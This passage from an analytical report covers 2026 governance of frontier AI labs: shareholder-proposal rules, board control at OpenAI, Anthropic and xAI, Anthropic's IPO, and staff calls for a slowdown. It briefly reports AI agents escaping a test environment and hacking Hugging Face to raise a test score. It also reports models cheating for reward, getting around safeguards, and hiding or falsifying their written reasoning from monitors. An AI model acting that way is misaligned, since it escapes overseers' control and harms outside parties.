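The public had until 20 November to comment, and the SEC could take a final vote before the 2027 season of annual meetings. Investors are already filing proposals for that season, and Palantir's deadline is 25 December. McRitchie wants the present rule to cover proposals already submitted, and no change to take effect until states have workable alternatives. Opponents are also asking Congress to hold hearings and, if the SEC goes ahead, to overturn the decision or pass a law giving investors the right to file proposals. Some supporters of rescission also favour a federal statute.

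Other changes have already made large investors more cautious. In February 2025 SEC staff revised their guidance on a short disclosure form that big passive funds use, and a fund that presses management for changes may now have to file a longer one. Zepralka and colleagues say many funds changed how they talk to companies as a result. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers.

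### What state law would leave

Without Rule 14a-8, state law and each company's bylaws would determine whether shareholders can make proposals and whether the company has to print them. Boards can often change bylaws without a shareholder vote, so a board that dislikes proposals could make them harder to file.

Shareholders might still be able to raise a proposal at the meeting itself, but the proposal for a workers' council at Amazon shows how little that can achieve. Its sponsor presented it at the meeting under the company's bylaws, after most shareholders had already sent in proxies authorising management to vote for them. Amazon counted exactly as many votes on it as on each of the other shareholder proposals, nearly all of them against, so management had evidently cast the absent shareholders' votes itself. Most investors probably never made a choice on the proposal, though Glass Lewis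 reads the result as a sign that they are reluctant to override the board.

Current rules sometimes forbid management to vote shareholders' proxies against a proposal that the company left out of its voting papers. The SEC has proposed allowing this unless the shareholder ticks a box to prevent it. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) also lists two alternatives, reversing that default or giving each proposal its own box. Either would make it harder for management to count a shareholder's silence as a vote against a proposal.

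A sponsor could avoid the problem by sending its own voting papers to shareholders, which a large pension fund can afford more easily than an order of nuns. Investors would also keep the right to vote against directors, though the Amazon results suggest that few large funds are ready to do so over AI.

Microsoft's promise to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027 came from a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026). The group has filed the same request at Oracle and Procter & Gamble. It also sponsored the proposals on AI data at Alphabet and Meta, so Rule 14a-8 has defenders on the right as well as among religious orders and unions.

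Microsoft was less accommodating during the 2025 shutdown, when it left an investor's proposal off its ballot without waiting for the SEC's opinion. Hutchinson and Ramonas described this as rare in *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan*. Microsoft's new promise probably lets the sponsors of the proposal on misuse of its AI seek a third vote at one more annual meeting, in December 2027, even if Rule 14a-8 no longer exists by then.

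## 2026: who holds the votes at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Outside shareholders cannot force OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI to hold back a model. A charity controls OpenAI's board, a trust and the founders share control of Anthropic, and Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market | Still private; has filed draft papers confidentially | Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 |
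| Who elects the board | The OpenAI Foundation | A trust elects four of seven directors and the founders three | Musk, with about 85% of SpaceX's votes |
| What other investors can decide | Nothing about who sits on the board | Almost nothing that the founders oppose | Almost nothing that Musk opposes |

### OpenAI's Foundation

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure, with conditions. Its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove those directors. The directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security matters, and a Foundation committee can stop a model's release.

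That committee has the most direct formal power to stop a launch at any of the three labs, because it can block a single product without dismissing anyone. But when the agreement took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would largely be overruling themselves if they blocked a launch.

OpenAI's investors have no public annual vote like those at Alphabet and Microsoft. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes the company as saying in June 2026 that a listing "may be a while" away. Investors could still weaken the Foundation by offering less for the shares. A law professor told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation, the company might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. Anthropic's sale has since made that request harder to justify, because buyers paid more than Anthropic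 had expected for shares with almost no influence.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, sold its shares at $83 each, above its range of $70 to $78. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the stock into five classes:

- **Class T** is a single share held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and can remove a majority of the directors.
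- **Class F** is a single share held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors.
- **Class A** is the stock the public can buy. All of it together carries the remaining 49.9%.
- **Class N** gives business partners such as Amazon and Google a share of profits but no vote, except where the law requires one.
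- **Class E** gives employees a vote on a few limited matters.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the founders' majority also applies to shareholder proposals. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Based on the published holdings, this gives the founders roughly 60% of the general vote. A proposal they oppose could win at most about 40%, which would embarrass the company but not bind it.

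Investors had slightly more influence before the sale, when holders of voting preferred stock elected one of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The founders now control the vote for every seat the trust does not fill. Anthropic had asked its existing shareholders to approve this control, according to *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* (The Information), so they evidently agreed to give up some of their own power.

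This structure protects Anthropic from investors who want more speed and from those who want more caution. Shareholders could not replace the directors to make the company give in if the Pentagon repeated its ultimatum, nor could they get a report on how the military uses Claude if the founders objected.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they lose no money if the company delays a product. They also have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out. To stop a release, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen. The board would then have to instruct the executives, and by that time the model could already be on sale.

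The trust can also lose its majority on the board if one of its seats is empty. In early October it had filled only three of its four seats, so the trust and the shareholders had each chosen three directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They could judge whether executives are being honest or reckless, but would probably need outside help to judge a technical claim that a model is safe.

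Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors after notifying a board committee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee, so management can object before the trustees make an appointment. Trustees serve one-year terms, which the trust can renew without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so it is hard to tell how secure the trust is. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic's staff have a formal power that Google's employees lack, because the stock Google gives its employees carries no votes. Anthropic's staff could refuse to help the founders override the trust, but they could not use that vote to block a contract.

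The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days. Public shareholders would then have more say over the board seats the trust does not fill. But directors would start serving staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some of them each year.

### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. An investor who objects to how xAI sells its Grok models now has to raise the matter as a SpaceX shareholder.

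Musk's stock gives him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). If every other shareholder supported a proposal that he opposed, it would win about 15%, roughly what the SEC's current rule requires for a proposal to be submitted a third time. Musk can also block his own removal as chief executive or chairman, because only Class B shareholders can vote on it and he controls those shares. Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* quotes the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk calling this "not common", since boards usually keep that power.

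SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas has since let companies restrict shareholders further:

- **Proposals:** A sponsor needs at least $1 million of stock or a 3% stake, according to Particle News, compared with as little as $2,000 under the federal rule. A pension fund could easily meet the Texas threshold, but some of the religious orders and individuals who have filed AI proposals elsewhere might not.
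- **Lawsuits on the company's behalf:** In a derivative suit, shareholders sue directors for harming the company, and any money recovered goes to the company. Texas's Senate Bill 29, passed in 2025, lets companies reserve these suits for holders of up to 3% of the shares. SpaceX chose the full 3%, which The Texas Lawbook puts at billions of dollars of stock.
- **Other claims:** Shareholders have to use arbitration and cannot join together in a class action.

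The limits on lawsuits could matter more for AI than the limit on proposals. Suppose directors ignored repeated warnings that Grok was helping criminals, and the company then paid large damages. At many companies a small shareholder could sue those directors, but at SpaceX hardly anyone except Musk and the largest institutions could.

In May 2026 the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and the Californian pension fund CalPERS objected to these arrangements in a letter described by The Texas Lawbook. They also objected to Musk being chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman while running other companies. Supporters of the Texas rules can answer that someone with a few thousand dollars of stock should not be able to take a company to court, and that SpaceX disclosed the terms before anyone bought shares. But some of those terms may not survive a legal challenge. Cape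 Fear Advisors' *The Three Layer Cake* reports that SpaceX described the law on where shareholders must bring federal securities claims as "unsettled" in its filing.

Musk could withdraw a model without persuading any investor, but SpaceX has no trust or foundation that could overrule him if he wanted to release a dangerous one.

### Whether these bodies have stopped a deployment

There is no public record of OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's trust blocking, delaying or changing a deployment. They might have done so privately, since neither has to publish its discussions. Executives may also drop a plan because they expect an objection, which would leave no trace.

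The nearest case is Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic at first withheld from wide release in 2026. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the founders cite it in a letter published with the prospectus, as evidence that they will move more slowly for safety even if that puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Withholding the model was a real act of restraint, but nobody has credited the trust with that decision. The refusal of the Pentagon's terms also came from management.

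The OpenAI board's short-lived dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 concerned who ran the company, and is not known to have changed a deployment.

### Investors that also supply computing power

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Both also rent chips to Anthropic and sell competing models (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Customers who buy Claude through cloud companies' marketplaces provided about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

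A supplier in that position could hurt Anthropic far more than a shareholder could, by delaying chips or promoting its own model to the same customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud companies may put their own computing needs first, and calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Zinner notes that suppliers also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. But having those rights does not show that suppliers have used them as pressure, and no public evidence shows Amazon or Google changing what Anthropic deploys.

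Their financial interest probably favours faster deployment, because they earn money when customers use Claude and their shares gain value as Anthropic grows. The contracts add to that pressure, since about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year from October 2026, slightly more than the $68 billion it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. If it held back a major model, its revenue might fall while it still owed those payments. The share sale gives it some protection for now, because it expects to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds.

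Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff is still the clearest documented case of a supplier influencing control of a frontier lab, though there is no sign that Microsoft was trying to change a particular product.

### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also said it had quietly weakened its safety pledges, lobbied for self-serving rules and used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

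As evidence that the pledges had weakened, the organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026). The signatories included people who rarely agree about AI, such as Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns of human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster development. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, also signed. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

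The campaign had no visible effect on the sale. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks had taken up their full option to buy extra shares, and the stock closed that day at $88.91. The organisers had published their statement on the day Anthropic set its share price, when big investors had already had more than three weeks to study the filing. Investors who agreed with the statement could refuse to buy, but those who bought shares to press for change would have been outvoted.

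Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly, perhaps partly because US securities law restricts what a company can say around a share sale. The first risk listed in its prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended or misaligned ways and may do so again, which partly answers the charge that Anthropic hides the danger.

The filing partly supports critics who accuse Anthropic of racing. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI, and most of the measures it favours for slowing development have to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic's defenders can argue that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take its place, which is also how managers defend keeping a military contract. Whether the founders keep their promise to accept competitive disadvantages for safety will therefore depend on how large a disadvantage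 they are willing to accept, and public shareholders will have no power to hold them to the promise.

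## July to December 2026: staff ask for slower AI development

Anthropic's founders want the whole industry to slow down together, and so do many employees of Anthropic and its rivals. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Earlier campaigns had asked one company to turn away a customer, but these employees were worried about the technology itself, regardless of who bought it.

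### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that the leading labs might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Its signatories asked the government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to stop, nor did they set a deadline or define the danger that would justify slowing down.

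The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) later recorded 1,324. Of the first 20 people listed, eight worked at Anthropic, four at Google, four at OpenAI or its Foundation, three at Meta and one at Thinking Machines, a smaller lab. These were the best-known signatories, and the organisers published no totals by company, so the list does not show where most signatories worked.

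A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Why they asked the government

A lab that slows down alone may only lose its place to a rival. The signatories wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down, and Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, although both would be better off if they cooperated.

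Suppose two labs each choose whether to race or slow down. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the first lab, in invented units, after allowing for the danger.

| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **First lab races** | 10 | 20 |
| **First lab slows down** | 2 | 15 |

The first lab does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 10 instead of 2 if the rival races, and 20 instead of 15 if the rival slows down. The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 10, though both would prefer the 15 they could get by slowing down together. Employees who ask their own company to slow down alone are asking it to accept 2. If a law reduced any lab's payoff from racing by more than 8, each lab would do better by slowing down, whatever its rival did.

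The law may prevent the labs from arranging this among themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

Real labs have slightly more freedom to slow down than the table shows, because a company that is several months ahead can wait a few weeks and still lead. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

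Because the signatories addressed the government, their employers also had no request to refuse. Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI supported the letter's aim in a company statement, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Employees took little risk in signing a letter that their own executives had signed, so the number of signatures doesn't indicate how many would refuse work or resign.

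### A resignation and a call for a slowdown

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in early September. He objected to the race between AI companies, whereas Google's Alex Turner had left over a military contract. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

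Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of this and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making models behave as people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Maxwell (2026) notes in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considered the current risks low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. By contrast, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 did so anonymously.

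Coxon is the only person known by name to have resigned from a frontier lab over catastrophic risk that autumn. Fortune reported in late November that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters.

Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, days after Coxon resigned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he feared that more capable agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

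1. Labs give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all backed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

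The resignation came just before the essay, but the timing is weak evidence that it caused the essay. Amodei had signed the July letter six weeks earlier, and neither of his reasons was pressure from staff. Berkowitz suggests a political motive. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI. Executives who proposed their own limits might avoid harsher ones.

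### The November proposals and their critics

At the end of September, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Two months later, Amodei asked for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and control of the overall pace. Under the speed limits, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block training or releases.

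The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. They wanted each lab to prove its safeguards work before going further. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would protect established companies from competition. Sacks argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a giant with one family of models can absorb but a small company adapting a model for one business cannot. Congress could exempt small developers, as California's SB 53 does with a computing threshold. But safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, and an exemption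 would leave out some of these.

Sacks also argues that slowing down would let China catch up. Amodei partly agrees, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments. A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits, which could include new medical treatments. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. This was a fair test of their sincerity, although the July signatories had explained why a lab that sincerely wanted to slow down might still not do so alone. Anthropic also made this argument. According to an article by Jason Hiner, quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), the company said a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

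Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. The protesters in November wanted a ban on self-improving AI, and the signatories of that month's statement against Anthropic accused the company of racing to build such systems. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes AI can be built safely.

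Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, but Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may resist it.

### Doubts about unreleased models

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The report relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models were far more powerful than anything on sale and had been hard, perhaps impossible, to control in tests.

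Mills describes two technical problems. The first is that labs train models by rewarding them for passing tasks, and a more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around its safeguards. The second is that researchers have relied on monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models have reportedly hidden that reasoning or written a misleading version.

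Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first. The sources were anonymous and Mills gives no figures, so "many" could mean a small share of either workforce.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed training a model so that it could improve security.

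### What the labs delayed

Amodei gave details on 30 November. Press reports tended to merge three separate decisions. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and limited its own staff's use of one model, according to passages quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had also put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

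| Decision | Reason given | Evidence that staff pressure caused it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in the summer | Their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests | Fortune called the pauses partly a response to employees' concerns; Altman blamed the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse were not good enough | None public |
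| Anthropic limited internal use of one frontier model | It was still testing the model and strengthening its controls | None public |
| Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January | To improve alignment and make the model harder to steal | None public |
| Anthropic will try a 14-day wait before a new model helps build later ones | To begin limiting self-improvement | Critics, including Coxon, had attacked the practice |
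| OpenAI adopted new safety requirements | They could slow releases | None public |

The summer pauses are the only case in which a reporter names employees' concerns as a cause, and the Fortune article does not explain the basis for that claim. Altman's explanation of OpenAI's pause is more convincing, since he told an interviewer that the attack had forced it. The pause was short, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

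Anthropic told Axios about its six-week delay before Axios published its report, so the report cannot have caused the delay. Employees may have argued for the delay internally, but nobody has said so. Amodei described the decision as proactive and said the delay could last longer if safety work was not far enough along by January.

The delay does not appear to have hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, though other news may have contributed. The company kept selling its existing models, so the delay would reduce revenue only later, if at all. It was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety work. That is a larger commitment than the delay, because those people are among the hardest to replace.

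### Agreeing with staff and yielding to them

Diane Greene abandoned a plan for Project Maven under staff pressure in 2018, and told Google's staff that the backlash was the reason. No lab leader has attributed the 2026 delays to staff pressure. Amodei signed the employees' letter on the day it appeared, so his later proposals are better evidence that he agreed with the employees than that they influenced him.

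Some employees want Anthropic to stop training new models, the demand that would cost the company most. Amodei has rejected it, and there is no sign that staff have changed his mind. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he has not said what evidence would persuade him.

Staff may still influence Amodei through hiring. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice, he says. This is an executive's account of the cost of harder hiring (H in the earlier inequality), and that cost would give labs a reason to agree with their staff before anyone protests. But the account flatters Anthropic, and Amodei names no practice that a rival adopted in this way.

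### Keeping a model inside the company

Employees at both companies have debated whether to stop releasing their best models and use them only internally. That would keep the models away from criminals who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and give the companies time to improve their safeguards.

Withholding a model from release would not stop it from escaping. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI when they escaped, and the model behind them was not on sale. A thief could also steal an unreleased model, and outside researchers would have less chance to find its faults. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted the objection, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

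On the scale set out earlier, a withheld model would count as heavily restricted even if the company used it constantly. A lab could gain from withholding a model, because it could use the model for research while its competitors and the public could not. If that research includes building the next model, development could speed up with fewer outsiders able to see it.

Anthropic's limit on its own staff's use of a model therefore addresses a danger that pausing public releases does not remove. The 14-day wait also addresses this danger, but it is less than a quarter as long as the shortest period that Amodei wants the law to require.
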